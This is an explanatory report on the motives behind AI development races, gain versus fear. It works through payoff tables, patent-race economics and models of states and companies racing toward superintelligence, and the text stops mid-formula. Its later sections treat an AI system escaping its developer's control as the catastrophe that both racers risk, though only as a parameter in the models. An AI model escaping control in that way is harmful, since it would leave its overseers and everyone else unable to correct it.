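# Do AI developers race for gains they can keep or from fear of a rival?

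## Two motives for racing and how to define them

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first to build more capable AI systems. A developer may race because the winner can keep the gains, or because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. Both motives often lead to the same behavior, so an outsider can't easily tell which one a developer has.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said it had put off pre-training its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) until at least January, citing safety and security. OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. A company that slows may lose customers and investors. It may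 also lose its protection against a rival that builds something dangerous or dominant. The difference matters for slowing the race, because a company racing for gains will respond if those gains shrink, while a company that fears its rival needs to know that the rival has slowed too.

### Races and excludable gains

An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technology race*, defines its subject as a competition between rival teams to be first to develop a powerful technology. An arms race, strictly speaking, is the military kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write mainly about states and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They count an actor as racing only if its main aim is to get there before the others. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating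 against Catastrophe*, define racing for companies by speed alone. Each firm picks a development speed between zero and one, where one is racing and zero is pausing. This definition is better for a question about motives because it doesn't assume one. In this report, "racing" therefore means developing at full speed, for whatever reason, and "holding back" means going slower.

A benefit is excludable if its holder can keep others from enjoying it. A car is excludable because it has a lock. A copy-protected computer program is also excludable, even though a million people could run copies of it without interfering with each other. National defense is not excludable, because an army that protects a country protects everybody in it. Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology in general as partially excludable, and AI seems to fit. A company can keep a model on its own servers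 and charge for every use, but it is harder to keep the underlying ideas from competitors. Political and military power can be excludable in a harsher way, since a state that can disarm its neighbor does not share the benefit with it.

The gain motive is racing to capture benefits that the winner can keep, and the fear motive is racing to avoid the harm that would follow if a rival won. Experimenters call these motives greed and fear, but they don't necessarily mean emotions. In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) use the words strictly for differences between payoffs, so a board of directors can have both motives even if none of its members feels greedy or afraid.

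### The payoffs

Suppose there are two developers, and each either holds back or races. One developer's payoffs look like this, and its rival faces the same table with the roles swapped:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | R | S |
| **Developer races** | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. If the rival is holding back, racing moves the developer from R to T, and T − R is the starting incentive. If the rival is racing, racing moves the developer from S to P, and P − S is the matching incentive. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, use T − R to measure greed and P − S to measure fear. They divide each by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs to compare games with different stakes.

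Suppose R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Against a rival that holds back, racing yields 5 instead of 3, so the starting incentive is 2. Against a rival that races, it yields 1 instead of 0, so the matching incentive is 1. The developer therefore has both kinds of reason to race. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, because racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, yet both get 1 when they race and would get 3 if they both held back.

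Swapping the last two payoffs, so that P = 0 and S = 1, removes the matching incentive. Two developers racing at full speed is now the worst outcome for both, perhaps because it ends in an accident. The starting incentive is still 2, but the matching incentive is −1, so a developer that sees its rival racing does better to give way. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other.

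If T is cut from 5 to 2 and the other original numbers are kept, racing alone pays less than mutual restraint. The starting incentive is then −1, and the matching incentive is 1 again. This game is the Stag Hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may be tempted to chase a hare and leave the rest with nothing. Each developer prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. With these numbers, it races if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to race. Two developers can therefore end up racing because each expects the other to, even though neither would gain by racing if the other held back.

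| Game | R | T | P | S | Starting incentive (T − R) | Matching incentive (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, other numbers | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, which illustrate how advocates of racing see the contest between powerful states. They warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, and the order is the same as in the top row. Classical game theory uses only that order, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides race. But the mix of reasons is reversed, which would matter if the payoffs changed. Suppose, for example, that a tax on a lone winner took 1.5 off T in both rows. In the top row, the starting incentive would fall to 0.5 and both developers would still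 race. In the bottom row, it would fall to −0.5 and the game would become a Stag Hunt, where two sides that trust each other can both hold back. So calling the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma, as people often do, doesn't establish which motive matters more.

It also assumes that both sides would rather neither raced (that R is greater than P), which needn't be true. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has round-by-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Over a whole race, two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who are always careless can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster is below about 13%, both do better when both are careless, and there is no dilemma.

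### Why the motives are hard to separate

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) warned that any lab or country that slows alone risks "commercial, strategic and technological defeat". The phrase covers both lost income and lost power. The two are linked because a rival that wins could exclude others from either, which is largely why its victory is frightening. If everyone shared in whatever the winner built, coming second would be nearly as good as coming first, and neither motive for racing would be strong.

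The two motives overlap in some formal models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and uses one number, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which the forum entry *AI race* describes, has a similar number, "enmity", for how much each team minds another team's victory. "Enmity" suggests a grudge rather than a prize, but the two numbers play much the same role. The overlap is only partial, because a careless rival might cause a disaster that hits everybody, and that is a reason to fear its victory even without the risk of exclusion.

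The two incentives also don't match the two motives exactly. A state that expects its rival to start racing soon might race even while the rival is standing still. This is preemption, moving early to stop the other side from moving first, and it means that T − R can include some fear. P − S can also include some gain, and lost profit is the clearest example.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, more slowly, with its rival's. If we leave out the risk of disaster and assume that one step forward doubles a firm's own profit while a step by its rival cuts that profit by a quarter, a starting profit of 1 gives R = 1, T = 2, S = 0.75 and P = 1.5. The matching incentive, P − S, is 0.75. This is the gain motive on a slightly smaller base rather than fear, because the firm loses the quarter whether or not it races, and racing doubles what remains.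 Fear of lost profit is a separate motive only if racing protects something the firm already has, such as customers who would otherwise leave for whoever is ahead.

Fear of domination, the other motive, mostly concerns states. It is the fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the mere possibility of such a lead could set off an intense security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others less safe. The possibility may be remote, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would allow complete domination at all. But a share of the revenue would do little to reassure a government that believes domination is possible.

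The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that, in its model, making defeat worse never turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A worse defeat lowers S, and also P, since a developer can race and still lose, but it doesn't change T or R. So fear of defeat, however strong, gives a developer no reason to start racing if it is sure its rival will keep holding back, though it is hard to be sure of that.

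Some developers also believe that their own victory would be better for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate this moral case from self-interest because it also assumes that a rival's victory would be much worse for people in general. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which could express fear of domination, the moral belief, or both. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the same company as the leader of the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Both descriptions could be accurate. One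 difference is that a sincere believer, unlike a profit-seeker, should be content for some trustworthy third party to win.

Developers may also race for reasons other than gain or fear. Some people want to beat the other side. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) notes that a player who cares more about beating the other player than about doing well will refuse to cooperate even in a Stag Hunt, and it compares Chicken to situations where people defend their honor or status at almost any risk. Prestige could motivate a laboratory or a government in the same way. Researchers may be curious whether they can build the technology. Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and an organization that has already hired staff and ordered chips may keep going out of momentum, without anyone deciding again that it should.

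### Four tests

Since developers have reason to present their motives in a good light, it is more useful to look at what they do when their situation changes. Four questions help:

1. Does the developer slow down when its rival verifiably stops?
2. Does it slow down when the prize is shared?
3. Does it slow down when it is far ahead?
4. Does it accept limits on its own lead?

The clearest way to tell the two motives apart is to see what a developer does when its rival stops, because the incentive to match a rival applies only while that rival is racing. A developer moved purely by fear should slow down, and one that wants the prize should carry on. Roussel and colleagues draw the same distinction for states. They work out how bad a state must think losing control of AI would be before it pauses, both when its rival pauses and when its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case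 for racing assumes, among other things, that somebody else is racing or soon will be. A government that relies on that case should therefore slow down if the assumption turns out to be false.

The word "verifiably" matters because a frightened developer has no reason to relax unless it can check that its rival is keeping to a limit. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble sustaining restraint when they can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. To allow such checks, Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. Even a verified stop may not reassure a developer if the rival can start again next month, so a developer that fails this test could still be afraid.

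Sharing the prize is a good test of which motive drives a race only if it's clear what the developers are sharing. If companies had to pool their profits, a company that wanted money would have less reason to race, but a state that feared conquest would be unaffected. If developers shared control of the technology itself, the loser would be both richer and safer, so both motives would weaken. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage makes it easier for two states to sustain a pause. But the model uses one number for both the prize and the threat, so this result doesn't show which of them was driving the race.

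A big lead should reassure a developer that fears being overtaken, so one that keeps racing from far ahead is probably after something other than safety from its rival. It may, however, have misjudged its lead or expect to lose it quickly. Slowing down from far ahead is much weaker evidence of a developer's motive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm cares only about profit, but it may still pause while the follower races because a disaster would end its profits.

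The last test is whether a developer would accept a cap on its own lead if the cap also bound its rival. A developer that only wants protection from its rival should accept, while one that wants the lead for its own sake, or believes the world needs it to win, should refuse. Anthropic has made a small sacrifice of this kind with a new rule, which Lotz describes as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. This gives up a little of Anthropic's lead, and no rival has to do the same. The coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed in September is easier to accept, because he expected it to sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the United States' lead in AI, so a developer could agree to it and still intend to win.

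## The value of winning and the cost of losing in innovation races

A company with a profitable product has something to lose if a rival invents a better one, while a newcomer may have nothing to lose. Economists who model research races between firms use this difference to estimate how much of a firm's motive is gain and how much is fear. Most of their models concern companies and count only profit, though *Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989) also applies its model to countries.

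### Splitting the incentive

Suppose a firm earns one profit today, another if it wins the race and another if its rival wins. Its full incentive is the profit from winning minus the profit from losing. Part of this is the gain over today (win minus today), and the rest is the avoided loss (today minus lose). Here are two firms with the same full incentive:

| | Today | If it wins | If its rival wins | Gain over today | Avoided loss | Full incentive |
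|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrant** | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| **Incumbent** | 100 | 120 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Each firm would pay up to 80 to turn certain defeat into certain victory. For the entrant, all 80 is new money, while three-quarters of the incumbent's 80 is money it already makes and wants to keep. The two firms could therefore have identical research budgets, which would reveal nothing about their different motives.

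Economists usually divide the incentive a little differently. Beath and his coauthors contrast a "profit incentive" with a "competitive threat". Ulph and Winters (1994) restate the model in *Strategic Manpower Policy and International Trade*, where the profit incentive depends mainly on win minus today, and the competitive threat on win minus lose. The threat therefore includes the gain, so the entrant faces a competitive threat of 80 even though it has nothing to lose. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, draw a similar line between a firm's stand-alone incentive, which is what it gains by innovating when nobody else would, and its incentive to preempt, which is what it gains by innovating instead of its rival. Under either pair of names, the fear is the larger incentive minus the smaller, which is 60 for the incumbent and zero for the entrant.

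The same problem affects the matching incentive, P − S. Suppose a firm that races alone always wins, two firms that both race have equal chances, and research costs nothing. The incumbent then has R = 100, T = 120, S = 40 and P = 80, and the entrant has R = 0, T = 80, S = 0 and P = 40. Both have a matching incentive of 40, but none of the entrant's comes from fear. Their starting incentives differ, at 20 for the incumbent and 80 for the entrant.

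### How the rival's chances change the incentive

In the model Ulph and Winters describe, two firms hire scientists to look for a cheaper way of making something, and the first to find it gets a permanent patent. Each extra scientist raises the chance of a discovery at any moment, but by less than the one before. If the rival hires nobody, a firm only has to decide how much an earlier discovery is worth, so the profit incentive determines its spending. If the rival hires without limit, the rival will almost certainly make the discovery at once, so the competitive threat determines the firm's spending instead.

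A simplified version shows what happens between these extremes. Let q be the probability that the rival will make the discovery if the firm doesn't. Without the discovery, the firm can expect today's profit with probability 1 − q and the loser's profit with probability q. The value of winning is then:

gain over today + q × avoided loss

The incumbent's incentive is 20 + 60q, and the entrant's is 80 whatever q is. If the rival is certain to succeed (q = 1), both firms have an incentive of 80. If the rival quits (q = 0), the incumbent's incentive drops to 20 and the entrant's stays at 80. The test of whether a firm slows down when its rival stops therefore works here, though not perfectly. Ulph and Winters treat these profit differences as the main influence on spending, not the only one, and a real entrant might slow down a little too.

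Ulph and Winters find that when firms can't copy each other, the competitive threat is typically larger than the profit incentive. Each firm then spends more when its rival does, and its expected profit falls as the spending rises. If the firms come from different countries, a government that subsidizes its own firm makes that firm more likely to win, but the foreign rival responds by spending more, and the subsidizing country ends up worse off.

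Imitation reduces the two incentives by different amounts. Ulph and Winters measure how much each firm's research helps the other on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formulas, a value of 0.5 lowers the competitive threat from 80 to 40 for both firms in the table, the entrant's profit incentive from 80 to about 53, and the incumbent's profit incentive from 20 to about −7. The incumbent would now prefer that nobody made the discovery, but it still has a reason to do research if the entrant does. The entrant does less research as the incumbent does more, because it can use the incumbent's results.

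A loser can even end up better off than before the race. If the incumbent would earn 105 after a rival's discovery, perhaps by licensing it cheaply, the avoided loss is −5 and the full incentive is only 15. Such a firm has some reason to let its rival make the discovery. Katz and Shapiro find that when firms can share discoveries in this way, industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

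### Whether incumbents innovate more than newcomers

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a reason to expect less innovation from a firm that is already doing well. He compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses a cost-saving process to a competitive industry. If the monopolist earns 100 with the old process and would earn 120 with the new one, it gains only 20 by inventing. The outside inventor can collect the whole 120 if the invention is drastic, meaning that the monopoly price with the new process would be below the old cost of production. Arrow proved that the monopolist also has less incentive when the invention is not drastic. Economists now call this the replacement effect, because part of the new profit only replaces profit the monopolist already had.

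But Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its market. In the formula above, this makes q zero, so the avoided loss drops out. He said that a temporary monopoly, whose market new firms can enter with their own innovations, should count as closer to competition. His result covers only the gain motive, so it doesn't show that a threatened incumbent will be slow to innovate.

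Gilbert and Newbery (1982) include the threat that a newcomer will win the race. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes their model as something like an auction: an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whichever spends more is certain to get it. Suppose that competition between the two would lower prices, so that a newcomer with the patent would earn 60 instead of 80, while the incumbent would still earn 40. The newcomer will bid at most 60. The incumbent will bid up to 80, since it earns 120 if it wins and 40 if it loses. The difference of 20 between their maximum bids is the profit that competition would destroy. The incumbent can therefore outbid the newcomer even though winning would raise its current profit by only 20, because it is mostly paying to keep the newcomer out.

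Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion depends on two strong assumptions, that the patent is the only way into the market and that the entrant cannot sell it. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that if firms can trade patents, entrants that are better at research always win the race. In the example, the incumbent and a victorious entrant earn 100 between them if they compete, but 120 if the incumbent buys the patent, so both can gain from a sale. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, reach a similar result for licensing. They add that when patent protection is weak, incumbents do research partly to strengthen their position in bargaining with successful entrants. The incumbent would still be better off without the entrant's discovery, since it has to pay for the license, but it could be spending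 on research to get a better price rather than to win.

Reinganum (1983) objected on different grounds that spending more on research doesn't guarantee a discovery. Suppose a drastic innovation would earn either firm 120 and leave the other with nothing, and that the incumbent earns 100 today while the entrant earns 0. In an auction for the innovation, both would bid up to 120. But if discovery is uncertain and the rival has a 50% chance of succeeding, the incumbent's incentive is 20 + 0.5 × 100, or 70, while the entrant's is still 120. The incumbent has less to gain because it keeps its current profits for as long as nobody succeeds. Reinganum showed that it therefore invests less than the entrant when the innovation is drastic, and in some other cases too.

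The result can reverse again when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one. Gilbert reports plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate. In the auction example, the entrant's incentive is the 60 it earns by winning. The incumbent's incentive is 20 + 60q, where q is its estimate of the entrant's chance of success, so it has more reason to race only if q is above two-thirds. Whether a profitable company races harder than a newcomer thus depends partly on how likely it thinks the newcomer is to succeed. Gilbert finds some support for the wider theory in empirical studies, but says that few of them account for the many conditions on which the theory's predictions depend.

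Some defensive moves involve giving up the prize. *Publish or Perish*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, points out that losing a patent race can sharply reduce a firm's revenue or drive it out of the market. It therefore argues that a firm about to lose may do better to publish its research, which can stop the rival from patenting the discovery. If publishing left the incumbent in the table with 70 instead of 40, it would gain 30 without winning the race. The entrant would have no such reason to publish, because it would earn nothing either way. Publishing of this kind is much better evidence of fear than a large research budget.

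### How preemption uses up the prize

A patent race can be over long before anyone makes the discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, show that a tiny head start can make a rival give up if it cannot leapfrog the leader. When research has several stages, a laggard may finish the next stage first, and competition survives. Gilbert compares a secure leader to a sailing boat that blocks the wind of those behind it and needn't go faster as long as none can pass. In other models he describes, the leader eases off, relying on what it has already learned, while the follower spends more to catch up. This is another reason why we can infer little about a leader's motive when it slows down from far ahead.

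Preemption also affects when firms adopt a technology that already exists. Suppose the technology gets cheaper every year and two firms are considering it. A firm with no rival would do best to adopt in year five. Adopting first in that year is worth 60, and adopting second is worth 30. Each firm would rather adopt slightly before year five than come second, so each tries to adopt before the other, and the adoption date moves earlier. If each year earlier lowers the first adopter's payoff by 10, this stops at year two, when adopting first is worth only 30, the same as adopting second.

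Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved that the threat of preemption equalizes profits between two firms, though the result doesn't generally extend to markets with more firms. They also found that if the advantage of moving first is small enough, both firms can adopt late, which is better for both. A firm may therefore adopt early because it expects its rival to, and earn no more than if it had come second, so early adoption isn't evidence that a firm expects to make a lot of money from being early.

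Two competing firms don't always rush. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe a market in which one firm enters early with a low-quality product while the other keeps developing the technology and later sells a better one. The later firm makes more money, and the firms don't lose the profits by racing to be first. This requires new customers, or existing ones who will still switch, when the better product arrives. A developer that expects the first successful product to lock in all the customers has less reason to wait.

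None of these patent and adoption models includes a disaster that would harm both the winner and the loser. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes one in its model of a race between AI companies.

### An illustration from search and chatbots

The table gives invented earnings for two hypothetical companies, an established search company that earns its money from advertising and a new company that makes a chatbot. The search company earns 100 today. It would earn 120 if it built the best AI service for answering questions, and 40 if the chatbot maker did. The chatbot maker earns nothing today and would earn 80 if it won.

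People may take their questions elsewhere, which threatens the search company. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) describes chatbots as destinations people visit instead of a search engine, whereas AI search appears automatically above the ordinary results. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a company that shows advertising with AI-written answers, and finds that its short-term advertising revenue falls when the alternatives improve. So the search company could have good reason to hurry even if AI answers add little to its profits. If the chatbot maker closed and nobody replaced it, the search company's incentive would fall from 80 to 20.

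But its gain might be larger than 20. Arrow's argument works best when the innovation is a cheaper way to make the same product. Gilbert notes that a monopolist with a new product can sometimes sell it alongside the old one and earn more than a newcomer that has only the new product. A search company, for example, can put AI answers above its usual results for some questions and show ordinary results for the rest.

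"Today" is also hard to define when the market is already changing. Suppose that other chatbots would reduce the search company's profit to 70 even if this rival disappeared. Measured from 70, the gain is 50 and the avoided loss is 30, instead of 20 and 60. The full incentive is still 80. Two analysts who agree about every possible outcome could therefore disagree about whether the company is mainly greedy or mainly afraid, because they use different baselines.

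The chatbot maker's motives can change too. If it wins and earns 80, it becomes an incumbent in the race to build the next generation. Suppose that winning again would raise its profit to 100 and losing would cut it to 20. Its full incentive is still 80, but now only 20 of that is gain and 60 is avoided loss. The company could now be racing mostly to keep what it won the first time, even with the same managers and research budget.

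## Who starts and who follows when the technology could cause a catastrophe

An AI system that escapes its maker's control could ruin both the winner and the loser of a race, whereas a patent race only leaves the loser poorer. This risk can remove a developer's reason to start a race but still leave it with a good reason to join one.

Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, shows this with a small model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted in August 2026. The prize is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The two players could be companies or states, although the arguments Papenhausen answers are mainly about the United States and China.

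### When it pays to start a race

If neither player builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds it and keeps control, the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which is negative because the winner takes something from the loser. The winner loses control with probability q, and then both get D, the payoff from catastrophe. A player that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter.

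The four payoffs are then:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- S = (1 − q)L + qD
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD

Since R is 0, the starting incentive T − R is simply T. It is positive when (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign. Rearranging gives the condition for starting a race:

q < W / (W + |D|)

L has dropped out, because neither T nor R involves losing to a rival.

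If W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. The table shows the game below and above that threshold.

| Chance of catastrophe | R | T | P | S | Starting incentive | Matching incentive | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | 5 | 9.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | −10 | 8 | Stag Hunt |

The threshold depends only on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. Hunter Ash, one of the commentators Papenhausen answers, argued that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". His claim holds only if the catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. A 10% chance is enough if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, as in the example, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen considers nine a conservative figure because the catastrophe would mean losing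 control of the future and probably extinction.

But the prize may be enormous too. One reader replied that getting superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen thought few government officials take this into account but the heads of AI companies might. If so, a chief executive could have a much larger W than the government of the same country. Raising W from 10 to 90 would raise the threshold from 10% to 50%, and the executive would want to start a race that the government would rather avoid.

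Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued, in *The Manhattan Trap*, that the contest between states is a trust dilemma (another name for a Stag Hunt) rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Besides loss of control, they count war between great powers and damage to liberal democracy among the dangers of racing, and these would lower T further. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the more general point that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly".

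### How fear makes a developer follow

For a player whose rival is already racing, the matching incentive is:

P − S = (1 − q)(W − L)/2

Joining gives the player an even chance of turning defeat into victory, a improvement of W − L. The player gets this benefit only if no catastrophe happens, which is why the incentive includes the factor 1 − q. The incentive depends on L but not on D, because the player faces the same risk of catastrophe whoever wins. The matching incentive therefore stays positive however terrible the catastrophe is, unless it is certain to happen.

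A player in a Stag Hunt therefore has to guess what its rival will do. If p is the probability that the rival races, racing pays when (1 − p)(T − R) + p(P − S) is above zero. The critical belief, the value of p at which the player switches, is:

(R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the critical belief is 10/(10 + 8), or 56%. If defeat would be much worse, with L at −50, T is still −10, but P falls to −34 and S to −58. The matching incentive rises from 8 to 24, and the critical belief drops to 10/34, or 29%. A state that put the chance of its rival racing at 40% would hold back in the first case and race in the second.

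Fear of defeat cannot lower the critical belief to zero. Even if defeat were as bad as the catastrophe (L = −90), the critical belief would be 20%. The prize has a stronger effect in this example because it enters both incentives. If L stays at −10 and W doubles to 20, the starting incentive rises from −10 to −2, the matching incentive rises from 8 to 12, and the critical belief falls to 14%. Once W passes 22.5, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a developer races even if it trusts its rival to hold back.

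In the model, it can also be hard to infer a developer's motive from its behavior. Suppose a company wants only the prize and has nothing to fear from losing the race (L = 0). At a 20% risk it won't start a race, since T is still −10. But if its rival races, the company bears the risk of catastrophe anyway, and joining gives it a chance of winning, which improves its payoff from −18 to −14. It would therefore race when its rival raced and stop when its rival stopped, just as a company afraid of losing would. So when the risk is high, a developer that slows down after its rival has verifiably stopped may still be motivated by the gains.

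Papenhausen assumes that a second racer adds no risk, which may make following look better than it is. Two racers may be more dangerous than one, because both hurry or because the loser's system can also get out of control. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with one racer and 30% with two. P falls to −27, which is worse than the −26 a player gets by holding back, so it shouldn't race, whatever its rival does. With L = −50, joining would remain worthwhile until the second racer raised the risk to about 54%. At lower risks, the result can be Chicken. If one racer brings a 5% risk and two bring 20%, each player wants to race alone (T = 5) but would rather give way (S = −14) than race together (P = −18). In a reply to a reader, Papenhausen agreed that if a loser's AI could also cause the catastrophe, mutual restraint might be the only stable outcome over a range of high risks.

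### When restraint might not last

The result that fear never starts a race depends on R being 0, meaning that two players who hold back today stay safe from each other indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that such safety would last. He wrote in 2024 that in a tight race any arms-control arrangement would be "extremely unstable", at least in the early phase around superintelligence, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

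Let k be the probability that mutual restraint collapses into a race between both players. Holding back is then worth kP instead of 0. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, P is −18 and T is −10, so starting a race is better if k is above 10/18, or 56%. If L is −50, P is −34 and the threshold falls to 29%.

These numbers equal the critical beliefs because two equal players in a race each have an equal chance of being the lone winner (T) or the lone loser (S), which puts P halfway between T and S. The decisions differ, though, because the critical belief is about whether a rival is racing now, while k is about whether a rival that is now holding back will keep doing so.

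Suppose k is 40%. With L = −10, holding back is worth −7.2, which is better than the −10 from starting. With L = −50, holding back is worth −13.6, and starting is better. Both players would still prefer this unreliable restraint to a certain race, which is worth −34, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The two cases differ only in how bad it is to lose. Fear of defeat can therefore start a race by preemption if the players don't expect restraint to hold.

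A player that expects its rival to break out secretly and win faces a worse outlook and should compare T with kS, which lowers the figures to 38% and 17%. But a pause may be useful even if it fails. If safety research during the pause cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, a later race between both players would be worth −9 with L = −10. Starting now is worth −10, so pausing would be better even if the players knew the pause would collapse. With L = −50, the later race would be worth −27, and starting now would be better only if k were above 37%.

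The online essay *why i think pause is impossible* argues that proposals for a pause rely on the folk theorem, a result about repeated games. It says that players can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future, because a player that cheats will suffer for it later. Superintelligence could end the game permanently, so there might be no chance to punish cheating. This objection is serious in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where only the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation, but weaker in a Stag Hunt, where a player that is confident its rival will hold back prefers to do the same even if nobody could ever punish it.

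### When somebody wins even if both hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organization RAND, models restraint differently. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them is certain to win the race to AGI. The winner gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of winning, where x is below 50%. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

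The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. If the expected gain from accelerating alone is smaller than the shared cost, the game is a Stag Hunt, a type of coordination game.

In this model, unlike Papenhausen's, making defeat worse can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let A = 100, x = 0.25 and c = 15. If the country that comes second gets 60, the left side is 0.25 × (100 − 60) = 10, which is less than 15, so neither country wants to accelerate alone. If the country that comes second gets only 20, the left side is 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20, which is more than 15, so both accelerate. This happens because restraint in this model is just a slower race, which each country has an even chance of losing. A country that fears losing therefore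 has a reason to improve its odds even if its rival keeps to the baseline pace.

The formula can't separate this dread from desire for the prize, because only the gap between A and B counts. Cutting B by 40 has the same effect as raising A by 40. The incentive to match a rival also depends on that gap, and equals (0.5 − x)(A − B). It doesn't include c because both countries bear c as soon as one accelerates.

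Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, and AGI could arrive in any of them. Until then, each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress. In one version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it. With the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers above, accelerating alone is worth 5 more than restraint when AGI arrives (20 − 15). If there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns each country at least 0.56 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 5 more. Restraint can therefore last even in a game that can end for good, but it becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. A slower pace may not earn more in the meantime, though, since a country that released better products first might well collect more revenue.

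The paper by Roussel and colleagues about a self-interested moratorium has a similar feature. They say that a pausing state halts temporarily to make its AI as safe as possible, but when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also makes a state faster, by the equivalent of 0.15 on their scale of capability. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if:

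cost of catastrophe ≥ (winner's advantage ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × rival's chance − 1

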